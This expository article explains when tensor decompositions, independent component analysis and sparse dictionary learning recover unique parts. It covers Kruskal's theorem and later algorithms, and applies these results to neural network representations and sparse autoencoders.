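If the weights are instead proportional, with 1 and 1 in the first slice and 2 and 2 in the second, then T₂ = 2T₁ and T₂T₁⁻¹ = 2I. This matrix doubles every vector, so every nonzero vector is an eigenvector. The rival split reproduces both slices, and so does any other split of T₁. The rotation ambiguity returns in full, and adding more slices in the same proportions would not remove it. The ambiguity can also be partial. If three parts have ratios 1, 2 and 2, the algorithm recovers the part with ratio 1 and the sum of the other two, but it cannot separate those two.

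With more than two slices, one can take two random weighted sums of them and proceed as before. According to Sivan, this works with probability one when A and B each have linearly independent columns and no two columns of C are parallel. The slices need not be square, but if they have ten rows, A can have at most ten linearly independent columns, so Jennrich's algorithm cannot handle more parts than dimensions.

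### Kruskal's theorem

Joseph Kruskal removed that restriction in 1977. His condition uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. Ordinary rank needs only one independent set of that size. Take the four columns

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1).

Their rank is 3 because the first, second and fourth are independent, but their k-rank is only 2 because the third is the sum of the first two. A matrix with two parallel columns has a k-rank of 1, no matter how many independent columns it has.

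Kruskal proved that if a tensor is a sum of r rank-one parts and

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 2,

then r is the tensor's rank and the decomposition is essentially unique. In the worked example all three k-ranks are 2, and their sum of 6 is just enough for r = 2. With proportional weights the two columns of C are parallel, k_C falls to 1, and the sum is one short. Jennrich's conditions amount to k-ranks of at least r, r and 2, which also meet the bound exactly.

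The theorem allows more parts than dimensions. In a 10-by-10-by-10 tensor whose vectors have no accidental dependencies, each k-rank is 10 and the condition permits up to 14 parts. If there are many slices and the columns of C are linearly independent, then k_C = r, the condition becomes k_A + k_B ≥ r + 2, and a tensor with 10-by-10 slices can have up to 18 parts.

This last case has a short proof. When the columns of C are independent, some weighted sum of the slices isolates each part, so the slices span the same space of matrices as the parts a₁b₁ᵀ, …, aᵣbᵣᵀ. If someone proposes another set of r rank-one matrices that also builds every slice, the new matrices must span that space as well, so each is a weighted sum of the old ones. But a sum of w old parts with nonzero weights has rank at least

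min(w, k_A) + min(w, k_B) − w,

and if k_A + k_B ≥ r + 2, this is at least 2 whenever w lies between 2 and r. The space therefore contains no rank-one matrices except the old parts and their multiples, and the new set is the old one rescaled.

The same reasoning shows that two-by-two slices are too small to identify three parts whose weights vary freely. Take three unit vectors in the plane, p₁, p₂ and p₃, at 120 degrees to each other. The matrices p₁p₁ᵀ, p₂p₂ᵀ and p₃p₃ᵀ span all the symmetric two-by-two matrices, including p pᵀ for every direction p. Any three distinct directions would therefore fit the slices equally well, no matter how many slices one collects.

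For tensors with m indices, the condition is that the k-ranks satisfy

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ ≥ 2r + m − 1.

A matrix (m = 2) can never meet the condition. Its two k-ranks would have to add up to at least 2r + 1, but each is at most r because it comes from a set of r columns. Extra indices make the condition easier to meet. With vectors of length 4, it can hold for up to 5 parts with three indices and up to 6 with four.

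Kruskal's condition is sufficient for a unique decomposition but not necessary in general, as Rhodes points out in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009). Harm Derksen showed in 2013 that some tensors that miss the inequality by one have several decompositions, so it can't be relaxed for all tensors. The proportional slices above are a very small example of such a tensor.

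### Replacing k-rank with ordinary rank

A single dependent set of columns lowers the k-rank of the whole matrix, even if all the other columns are independent. Lovitz and Petrov (2023), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, avoid this by using ordinary ranks and checking each group of parts separately. For a group S of parts, let A_S, B_S and C_S be the matrices that keep only the columns belonging to that group. The decomposition is unique if

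rank A_S + rank B_S + rank C_S ≥ 2|S| + 2

for every group S of two or more parts, where |S| is the number of parts in the group. With m indices, the right-hand side becomes 2|S| + m − 1. Every decomposition that satisfies Kruskal's condition satisfies this one.

To see the difference, use the four columns from the k-rank example for A, and for B use the same vectors with the last two exchanged:

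A: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

B: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0).

Let C have four independent columns. The k-ranks of A, B and C are then 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8, short of the 10 that Kruskal's condition requires. But the dependent columns in A belong to parts 1, 2 and 3, and those in B to parts 1, 2 and 4. Each of these groups has ranks adding up to 8, which is what Lovitz and Petrov require of three parts. The other groups also meet their condition, so the decomposition is unique. One can confirm this by hand, since a weighted sum of the four matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ has rank one only if exactly one weight is nonzero.

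Lovitz and Petrov's proof starts from two decompositions of the same tensor. Subtracting one from the other gives a set of rank-one tensors that sum to zero. They show that this set must split into smaller groups that each sum to zero, and that the splitting can continue until every group is a pair with one member from each decomposition. The members of each pair cancel, so they are the same part.

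### Finding the unique decomposition

A tensor may have only one decomposition and still be hard to decompose. Computing the rank of an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every tensor. Kruskal's proof establishes uniqueness without giving a procedure for finding the parts. In 2014 Bhaskara and three co-authors offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for all tensors that satisfy his condition. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the tensor's size.)

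*An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, 2026) gives an algorithm that searches for weighted sums of slices whose rank is unusually low, which happens when the weights cancel several parts at once. From these weights it recovers a compressed version of one of the three factor matrices, which it uses to cancel enough parts for Jennrich's method to work on the rest. For a tensor of size n in each direction, the running time is n^O(k), where k is no larger than the smallest of the three k-ranks. This is polynomial when one k-rank is small, as in the previously unsolved case of k-ranks r, r − 1 and 3, but exponential when the three k-ranks are about equal and barely meet Kruskal's condition.

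Bhargava and colleagues say they gave the first algorithmic proof of Kruskal's theorem. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, instead credit a 2014 algorithm by Domanov and De Lathauwer, which uses a similar idea. They also found that an algorithm that works by locating the low-rank sums of slices is unlikely ever to run in polynomial time, because it would implicitly solve an NP-hard problem.

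Sivan then found an algorithm that avoids the search, which answered the 2014 question affirmatively. The algorithm uses the tensor and a random vector to compute a larger matrix in which each part contributes a piece of rank two. It then chooses a second random vector that the first matrix sends to zero, and uses it to compute another matrix made of the same pieces with different weights. As in Jennrich's method, an eigenvalue computation then separates the pieces. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and succeeds with probability one under Lovitz and Petrov's condition, and therefore also under Kruskal's.

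Some conditions are also easier to check than others. Computing a k-rank is NP-hard, and confirming directly that 100 columns have a k-rank of 50 would mean examining about 10²⁹ sets. Lovitz and Petrov's condition refers to every group of parts, but Sivan points out that it can be checked without examining each group. The quantity to check, the sum of a group's ranks minus twice its size, is submodular (it has diminishing returns), so known algorithms can find its minimum in polynomial time. An analyst can therefore decompose a tensor without knowing beforehand whether the answer is unique, and then test the parts. If they pass, the tensor has no other decomposition with that many parts or fewer. Uniqueness remains undecided if they fail, because this condition, too, is sufficient but not necessary.

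### Noise

All of this assumes that the array exactly equals a sum of r parts. Measured data seldom do, so people usually look for the r parts whose sum comes closest. If those parts satisfy Kruskal's condition, no other r parts have exactly the same sum, but another set of parts with a slightly different sum may fit the data equally well.

The worked example shows how sensitive the decomposition can be to measurement error. If the second slice's weights are 1 and 1.01 instead of 1 and 2, its rows become (1, 1.01) and (0, 1.01). The k-ranks are still 2, 2 and 2, so the decomposition is still unique. But if a measurement error of 0.01 changes the slice's top right entry from 1.01 to 1, T₂T₁⁻¹ becomes diag(1, 1.01), with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second eigenvector should be (1, 1), so the error has turned it by 45 degrees. With the original weights, the same error turns it by about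 0.3 degrees.

Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan proved a version of Kruskal's theorem that takes this into account, in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013). They use a robust k-rank, for which every set of k columns must be independent by a definite margin. If the robust k-ranks add up to at least 2r + 2 and the vectors are not too long, then any r parts whose sum is close to the tensor must be close to the true parts. The errors in the parts can exceed the error in the sum by at most a factor polynomial in the number of parts, the size of the tensor and the inverse of the margin. In the example with weights of 1 and 1.01, the columns of C are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are so close to dependent that the theorem gives only a very weak bound on the errors.

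The robust theorem is also of little use when the number of parts is as large as Kruskal's condition allows. Random vectors of length d have full k-rank with probability one, so a decomposition into up to about 3d/2 random parts is unique. However, according to *The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods via conditioning of random matrices* (2020), the robust theorem gives a polynomial error bound at that limit for at most an exponentially small fraction of random matrices, because there are so many sets of d columns that one is almost certain to be nearly dependent. This is a good reason to want k-ranks well above the minimum, although it does not prove that the actual errors are huge.

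The choice of algorithm also affects how accurately the parts can be recovered. Jennrich's method reduces all the slices to two, and two parts whose weights are easy to tell apart over many slices may have nearly equal ratios in those two. *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable* (2018) proves that for some tensors, and for all tensors close enough to them, algorithms of this type can magnify rounding errors without limit. In its experiments on random tensors, they lost a few digits of precision. *Complete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time and Polylogarithmic Precision* (2022) cites a proof that Jennrich's algorithm tolerates small enough noise on suitable symmetric tensors, and presents a numerically stable algorithm for a restricted class of them. Sivan's algorithm is guaranteed to work only in exact arithmetic, so for now it shows what is computable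 in principle more than what to run on noisy data.

### The wrong number of parts

The theorems assume that r is known, but an analyst usually has to guess it. Guessing too high destroys uniqueness, because one can split a part with vectors a, b and c into two parts that share a and b and have third vectors c′ and c − c′, for any c′. The fit remains perfect, so the analyst can't detect the wrong guess from the error. Because of this loss of uniqueness, *Tensor decompositions and algorithms, with applications to tensor learning* (2021) advises against simply choosing a generous upper bound for an unknown rank.

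Checking Kruskal's condition reveals this mistake when the data are exact. The two halves of a divided part have parallel columns in both A and B, so k_A and k_B drop to 1 and the sum k_A + k_B + k_C falls far short of the required 2r + 2. More generally, the theorem guarantees that when an exact decomposition satisfies the condition, its number of parts r equals the rank of the array, so it cannot have too many parts.

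With too few parts, an exact fit is impossible, and the fitted parts may be blends of true ones. One would at least expect the error to reveal the problem, but for some tensors it does not. Consider the tensor with slices

T₁, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and T₂, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).

Here T₂T₁⁻¹ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its only eigenvectors are the multiples of (1, 0). Two parts would require two independent eigenvectors, so the rank must be higher than 2, and it is 3. Two parts can still approximate the tensor as closely as we like. One such approximation is N times the rank-one tensor built from three copies of (1, 1/N), minus N times the one built from three copies of (1, 0). For N = 1,000, every entry is within 0.001 of the target. The two parts have strengths of about 1,000 and nearly cancel. A fitting program will keep increasing their strengths to improve the match,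 without ever reaching a best fit. Statisticians call this CP degeneracy, the subject of *CP Degeneracy in Tensor Regression* (2020).

A tensor's border rank is the smallest number of parts that can approximate it arbitrarily well, which in this example is 2. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz proved that the border rank equals the rank for every tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition, and even for those that miss it by one. Fits with fewer than r parts therefore cannot get arbitrarily close to such a tensor. An analyst with exact data could add parts one at a time and stop when the lowest achievable error reached zero.

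Noise makes that stopping point harder to identify, because extra parts can keep reducing the error by fitting the noise. Tuller, Ballard and colleagues (2026), in *Newton's Method for CP Decomposition*, call choosing the rank a difficult problem and say that in practice people have to try many values. Even with the right rank, the least-squares problem is nonconvex, so a fitting program can stop at a set of parts that isn't the best.

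## How independence removes the rotation

Factor analysis can't determine the rotation of the hidden factors because it uses only the covariances of the measurements. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses their full distribution, which determines the rotation if the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian.

### The model and whitening

Suppose n microphones record n people talking at once. ICA models the recordings as

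x = As = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ,

where x lists the n recorded values at one moment, the sources s₁, …, sₙ are the unknown voices, and the column aⱼ of the mixing matrix A gives the loudness of voice j at each microphone. The sources are random and independent, meaning that knowing some of their values gives no information about the others. The task is to find A from many samples of x alone. If A is invertible, the voices then follow from s = A⁻¹x. Since a column can absorb any change in its source's scale, ICA gives every source a mean of zero and a variance of one.

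With these conventions, the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. For any rotation R, AR gives the same covariances as A, so the covariances don't determine A, but they narrow the possibilities for A considerably. One can use them to compute a matrix V for which the entries of Vx are uncorrelated and have variance one. This step is called whitening. The whitened data are z = Vx = Qs, where Q = VA. Pavan and Miranda (2018) prove in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* that Q must be orthogonal, which means it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For ten sources, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from 100 to 45.

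If the sources are Gaussian, the data cannot determine the rotation that remains after whitening. The probability density of independent Gaussians with equal variances depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of data points is round and looks the same after any rotation. Kanavati and colleagues compare this case to a circle and the case of two uniformly distributed sources to a square. We can easily see that a square has been rotated and turn it back, but its four sides look alike, so the order and signs of the axes remain unknown.

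### Comon's theorem

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gives the general result. If the sources are independent and non-constant and A is invertible, then A is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The theorem also covers more measurements than sources, as long as the columns of A are linearly independent.

Comon's proof relies on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant.

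To apply this, suppose that y is another set of independent sources for the same whitened data. Then y = Ms for some orthogonal matrix M. If M only reorders the sources and flips signs, the two solutions are essentially the same. Otherwise some column of M has at least two nonzero entries, so the corresponding true source appears in at least two of the sources in y. These are independent, so the true source they share must be Gaussian. M cannot have exactly one such column, because if every other column had a single nonzero entry, the last column, which is perpendicular to all of them, would too. So at least two of the true sources are Gaussian, which the theorem's assumption rules out.

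The reason that Gaussians are the exception lies in the characteristic function, a transform of a distribution whose logarithms add when independent variables are summed. For two sources with weights a₁, a₂ in one sum and b₁, b₂ in the other, independence of the sums requires

ψ₁(a₁ω₁ + b₁ω₂) + ψ₂(a₂ω₁ + b₂ω₂) = g₁(ω₁) + g₂(ω₂),

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the logarithms for the two sources. The right-hand side has no term that combines ω₁ with ω₂, so all such terms on the left must cancel. Pavan and Miranda explain that if all four weights are nonzero and the two sums aren't multiples of each other, this can happen only when ψ₁ and ψ₂ are polynomials. The only random variables for which the logarithm is a polynomial are constants and Gaussians.

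Theis gave a simpler proof in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, and Hyvärinen and colleagues present a similar one that resembles Jennrich's algorithm. At any point z, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density of the whitened data equals QDQᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of the individual sources' log-densities. If the sources are not Gaussian and their densities are smooth enough, there is a point where the diagonal entries of D all differ, and the eigenvectors of the matrix at that point are the columns of Q. A Gaussian's log-density is quadratic, so its second derivative is the same everywhere. If all the sources are Gaussian with equal variance, D is a multiple of the identity at every point, so every vector is an eigenvector.

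### Two uniform sources

One can find the axes by measuring how far each candidate component is from Gaussian. A common measure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and variance one is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions and positive for heavy-tailed ones. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) mentions that statisticians also use kurtosis to test for normality and to detect clusters.

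A uniform variable with variance one ranges from −√3 to √3. The average of its fourth power is 1.8, so its excess kurtosis is −1.2. Now take two such sources and look along a direction at angle θ to the first axis, y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ. Its excess kurtosis is

−1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis is −1.2 at 0 degrees, −0.9 at 22.5 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees, then returns to −1.2 at 90 degrees. An analyst who sees only the whitened data can therefore try every angle and keep one where the excess kurtosis is furthest from zero.

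Covariances can't determine the rotation, because the components along any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. But the components along directions at 45 degrees to the source axes are dependent. The first, (s₁ + s₂)/√2, reaches its maximum of about 2.45 only when both sources are at their maximum, and then the second, (s₁ − s₂)/√2, must be zero.

With two Gaussian sources, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle. If only s₂ is Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 cos⁴θ, which still identifies the first axis, and the second axis is perpendicular to it. This is why the theorem allows at most one Gaussian source.

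Excess kurtosis can also be zero for a variable that is not Gaussian. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has variance one and excess kurtosis zero. Two such sources are identifiable by Comon's theorem, but an algorithm that uses only kurtosis could not separate them. Each source's sixth power averages 9, compared with 15 for a Gaussian, so a search using sixth powers could separate them.

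Finding the rotation takes a lot of data when the sources are nearly Gaussian. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg, in *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, studied Gaussian sources contaminated with a small amount of another distribution. Their results suggest that if the contamination shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of samples, the data determine only AAᵀ, which leaves the rotation unknown.

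### The cumulant tensor

ICA can also be written as a tensor decomposition. Cumulants are statistics that add up when independent variables are summed. The second cumulant is the variance, and for a variable with variance one, the fourth is the excess kurtosis. For a vector x, the fourth cumulants form an array with four indices, and Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give its formula as

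K = λ₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + … + λₙ aₙ⊗aₙ⊗aₙ⊗aₙ.

Here λⱼ is the fourth cumulant of source j, and a⊗a⊗a⊗a is the rank-one array with entries aᵢaⱼaₖaₗ. This is a CP decomposition whose factors are the columns of A. If the columns are linearly independent and no λⱼ is zero, Kruskal's condition holds for all n ≥ 2, so the array determines the columns.

The covariance matrix is the corresponding sum with two indices, a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₙaₙᵀ, which has the usual rotation ambiguity. All cumulants of a Gaussian beyond the second are zero, so Gaussian sources contribute nothing to the higher-order arrays. Comon describes ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which "can only impose independence up to the second order" and therefore returns perpendicular directions. The columns that ICA finds can be at any angle to each other.

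Even Gaussian sources can be separated if their variances change over time. Suppose the speakers' average loudness differs between two stretches of a recording. The covariance matrices of the two stretches are AD₁Aᵀ and AD₂Aᵀ, where the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the speakers' variances. These are two slices of a tensor, so Jennrich's algorithm finds A if each speaker's variance changes by a different ratio. Hyvärinen and colleagues list changing variances as one of three standard ways to make linear ICA work, along with non-Gaussian sources and sources that are each correlated over time in a different way.

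### More sources than measurements

In overcomplete ICA, there are more sources than measurements, so finding the mixing matrix and finding the sources become separate problems. The mixing matrix is identifiable if no source is Gaussian and no two of its columns are parallel. Two microphones are thus enough, in principle, to determine how loudly each picks up three non-Gaussian voices. This may require higher-order cumulants, since three columns in the plane miss Kruskal's condition by one for the fourth-order array but satisfy it for the sixth-order one.

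A single Gaussian source can now cause trouble. Wang and Seigal prove that a mixing matrix without parallel columns is then identifiable, whatever the distributions of the other sources, if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ equals b bᵀ for some new direction b. Their counterexample has columns a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1). For b = (1, 2),

b bᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ,

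so b can replace a₃ as the Gaussian source's column if one makes suitable changes to the other two sources. In higher dimensions there is more room. Wang and Seigal show that almost every mixing matrix with up to n(n − 1)/2 columns of length n is identifiable, which allows 45 sources for ten measurements.

However, knowing A is no longer enough to recover the sources. With the three columns above, the measurements are s₁ + s₃ and s₂ + s₃. Raising s₃ by any amount and lowering s₁ and s₂ by the same amount leaves both unchanged. So even an analyst who knew every direction exactly would need a further assumption, such as that few sources are active at once, to decide which ones were active on a particular occasion.

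### Nonlinear mixing

If the mixing x = f(s) can be any smooth, invertible function, requiring the components to be independent determines almost nothing about them. Darmois described why in the 1950s. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, because it is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. Height and this percentile are therefore independent components that together determine both height and weight. But so are weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one can start from any smooth function of height and weight and construct a second component independent of it in the same way, so any such function could count as an independent component. Requiring the components to be non-Gaussian does not help, since one can transform each of them separately to have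 any distribution.

Extra information can solve this problem. In one version, an observed auxiliary variable, such as the segment of a recording or the country the data came from, changes the distributions of the sources but not the mixing function. The mixing function then adds the same term to the log-density of x in every segment, so subtracting one segment's log-density from another's cancels it. The differences give linear equations relating one candidate set of components to another. With enough segments, and enough variation between them, the two sets can differ only by a linear transformation, which ordinary ICA resolves. Even then, one may recover only some function of each source, such as its square.

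Another solution is to restrict the mixing function. If f preserves all distances locally, it must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which reduces the problem to the linear case. Recent research therefore considers functions that only approximately preserve distances.

### Representations learned by neural networks

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) apply this last idea to the vectors inside trained networks. They call a representation statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained copy of the model has the same one, up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it also matches the real factors that generated the data. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data is only statistically identifiable, because everyone with enough data gets the same line but the true relationship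 is a curve.

Their first theorem concerns networks with the same outputs. Suppose that the map from an internal layer to the output stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then, under some technical conditions, the internal representations of two such networks agree after a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the representation and c depends on its dimension. A second theorem shows that whitening and ICA can reduce the remaining freedom to reordering and sign flips, if the ICA search has well-defined optima. The first bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so for L = 0.01 the permitted error is already more than twice the diameter of the whole representation. The theorem explains why networks that preserve distances should have more stable representations, but for realistic networks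 the evidence has to come from experiments.

The first experiment used pairs of small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, trained on images of handwritten digits. As predicted, the two-dimensional representations within each pair agreed better when the decoder distorted distances less, even though the reconstructions were imperfect.

Nelson and colleagues then compared pairs of larger, separately trained models. For each pair, they measured the mismatch after only reordering coordinates and flipping signs, after the best rigid alignment (here also allowing rescaling), and after running ICA on each model. Finding the best rigid alignment requires knowing which vectors in the two models belong to the same input, whereas ICA processes each model on its own. They define the efficiency of ICA as the fraction of the rigid alignment's improvement that ICA achieves.

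For two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the mismatch was 0.219 of the diameter with reordering alone, 0.202 with ICA and 0.150 with the rigid alignment, an efficiency of 25 per cent. The efficiency was 40 per cent for two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 and highest, at 59 per cent, for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. ICA therefore removed some of the rotation ambiguity in every case, but most of it remained for the language model. These figures were measured on the models' training data. They also can't show whether ICA fell short because the search failed or because the representations contain no truly independent components.

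ICA does better when the true factors are known. On four image datasets with labelled factors such as colour and position, running ICA on an ordinary autoencoder raised its average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised models scored 0.59. Modularity is the degree to which each coordinate encodes only one factor. The paper calls this result state of the art, but its appendix lists another method, QLAE, with higher modularity on all four datasets.

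The last experiment tested whether the axes that ICA finds are useful. Nelson and colleagues took a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells and trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been disabled. They tested the classifiers on plates of cells held out from training. For all six genes, ICA scored higher than whitening alone, by 0.004 to 0.025 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random rotation of the whitened data contains the same information, but it scored lower than ICA every time, by 0.023 to 0.043. The gains are modest, but the results are good evidence that some axes are better than others for a classifier that uses one coordinate at a time.

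### What could be independent in a set of weights

A trained network has one fixed set of weights, so there are no random samples of it to which one could apply ICA. What varies from input to input is which mechanisms the network uses. If P₁, …, P_C are the parameter components and g₁, …, g_C their causal importances, one could write the weights in use on a given input as

g₁P₁ + … + g_C P_C.

This sum has the same form as the ICA model, with the components as the columns of the mixing matrix and the importances as the sources. The importances would easily meet the requirement that sources not be Gaussian, since the importance of a mechanism that is fully on for 10 per cent of inputs and off for the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 5.1. However, nobody observes this sum directly, because the importances come from a fitted decomposition.

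There is also little reason to expect the importances to be independent. A language model reading computer code presumably needs many mechanisms at once that it doesn't need for a poem. Suppose that two mechanisms are each used on 10 per cent of inputs. If they were independent, they would be used together on 1 per cent. If the actual figure is 8 per cent, the correlation between their importances is about 0.78.

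ICA cannot return both of these mechanisms, even with unlimited data, because whitening forces its components to be uncorrelated. If one component is g₁, the other must be a multiple of g₂ − 0.78g₁, apart from a constant. ICA would not choose that pair if it maximized total kurtosis, because the pair's total is about 23, while g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂ have a total of about 27, the highest of any pair. The corresponding directions in weight space are P₁ + P₂ and P₁ − P₂. An analyst would report one part for what the two mechanisms have in common and another for the contrast between them, although the network uses neither as a unit.

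One way to allow for dependence is to look for independent groups of sources instead of independent individual sources. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that this grouping is unique if no group can be split further into independent ones. In the example, P₁ and P₂ would form one group, and the method would identify the plane they span. But independence doesn't determine their directions within that plane, so the rotation ambiguity remains inside every group of mechanisms that the network tends to use together.

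## How sparsity can make a decomposition unique

Unlike ICA, sparse dictionary learning doesn't need the parts to be independent. It assumes instead that only a few of them are active at a time, and models each data vector as

x = Dz.

The columns of D, called atoms, form a dictionary, and the code z lists the amount of each atom in x. There may be more atoms than dimensions, but each code is m-sparse, meaning at most m of its entries are nonzero. The task is to find both D and the codes from many data vectors.

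### Spark and unique codes

Suppose first that we know D and its atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (2, 2) has only one 1-sparse code, because 2(1, 1) is the only way to write it as a multiple of a single atom. But (2, 1) has three 2-sparse codes, because it equals 2(1, 0) + (0, 1), (1, 0) + (1, 1) and 2(1, 1) − (0, 1).

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Here it is 3, because no two atoms are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different m-sparse codes. To see why, suppose Dz = Dz′ for two m-sparse codes. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries. If it had any, the corresponding columns would be dependent, which is impossible because there are fewer of them than the spark. So z = z′. Conversely, if some set of 2m or fewer columns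 is dependent, we can split the terms of that dependency across the two sides of an equation, with at most m on each side, which gives one vector with two different m-sparse codes.

The spark of a dictionary with dependent columns is its k-rank plus one. Random atoms of length 768 have a spark of 769 with probability one, however many there are, so every code with up to 384 active atoms is unique. Noisy data require a stronger condition, usually the restricted isometry property, which requires Dz to have nearly the same length as z for every sufficiently sparse z.

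### Unique dictionaries

Even with a large spark, the dictionary itself is unique only if the data contain enough different combinations of atoms. If every data vector uses the same two atoms, for example, all the data lie in one plane, and any two non-parallel directions in that plane would fit the data equally well.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove how many samples are enough. When each sample uses one atom (m = 1), the data lie on lines through the origin, and each line gives one atom. When each uses two (m = 2), the vectors that use atoms 1 and 2 fill one plane, and those that use atoms 1 and 3 fill another. Another dictionary of the same size has only finitely many pairs of atoms, so with enough samples one of its pairs must account for several vectors from the first plane, and therefore span that plane.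 The same is true of the second plane. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of atom 1. In general, if the true dictionary has a spark above 2m, m + 1 random codes for every set of m atoms are enough.

The strengths of the atoms must vary too. If atoms 1 and 2 have equal strength whenever both are active, another dictionary could replace them in those cases with the single atom a₁ + a₂.

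With 16 atoms and 3 active at a time, there are 560 possible sets, so 2,240 samples suffice. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, which is realistic for a small language model, the theorem requires about 10⁹⁸ samples. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and later theorems require only the combinations that actually occur.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers apply dictionary learning mainly through the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct the activations inside a larger one. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear step that leaves few nonzero entries. Its decoder multiplies the result by the dictionary D. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries, while a standard SAE uses a ReLU and penalises the sum of the entries. Researchers usually call the learned atoms "features" and try to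 interpret each one.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) connect TopK SAEs to Hillar and Sommer's theorem, showing that the dictionary is unique if the SAE has no reconstruction error, the data are varied enough, and the encoder recovers every sparse code from its decoded vector. They tested this with a TopK SAE and a standard SAE on 50,000 artificial vectors in 8 dimensions, each made from 3 of 16 random atoms. The average cosine similarity between paired learned and true atoms, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular, was 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for the standard one. But both SAEs were given the correct number of atoms, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

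### Three recent theorems

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs without biases whose decoder is the transpose of the encoder. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the last two point in opposite directions, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No other method could do better here, because the activation contains only the difference between the last two strengths. Cui and colleagues prove that the best SAE is unique and correct in the limit where each feature is almost always off, if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features and no two feature directions form an acute angle. In that limit two features are almost never active together, so this is essentially the easy case m = 1.

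In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) allow a data vector to contain several features and the total number of features, n, to be unknown. They assume that each data vector contains at most a fixed number of features with nonnegative strengths, that these strengths are not too small on average, and that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. They also assume that, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 features. For the two overlapping mechanisms in the earlier ICA example, the share is 80 per cent.

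Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training procedure finds every feature if the feature directions are random, the features are about equally common and the SAE is wide enough. For features that appear three at a time with equal strength, the required width can be a million times the number of features, although in simulations a width of a few times the number of features was enough. The limit on coincidence seems to matter in practice, since in a simulation with 256 features the share recovered fell sharply as the coincidence rate approached 1/√256, or about 6 per cent.

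Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two trained SAEs of the same size must agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. Their theorem requires the following:

- Both SAEs reconstruct every input with a small error.
- The atoms used by any two inputs, taken together, satisfy the restricted isometry property.
- For each atom, there are two inputs whose active sets have only that atom in common.
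- The strengths within each active set vary in every direction.

The two dictionaries then match except for order and sign, and so do the codes, with errors that shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The third condition serves the same purpose as the two intersecting planes, but only for combinations that occur. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that their original fourth condition was too weak and replaced it.

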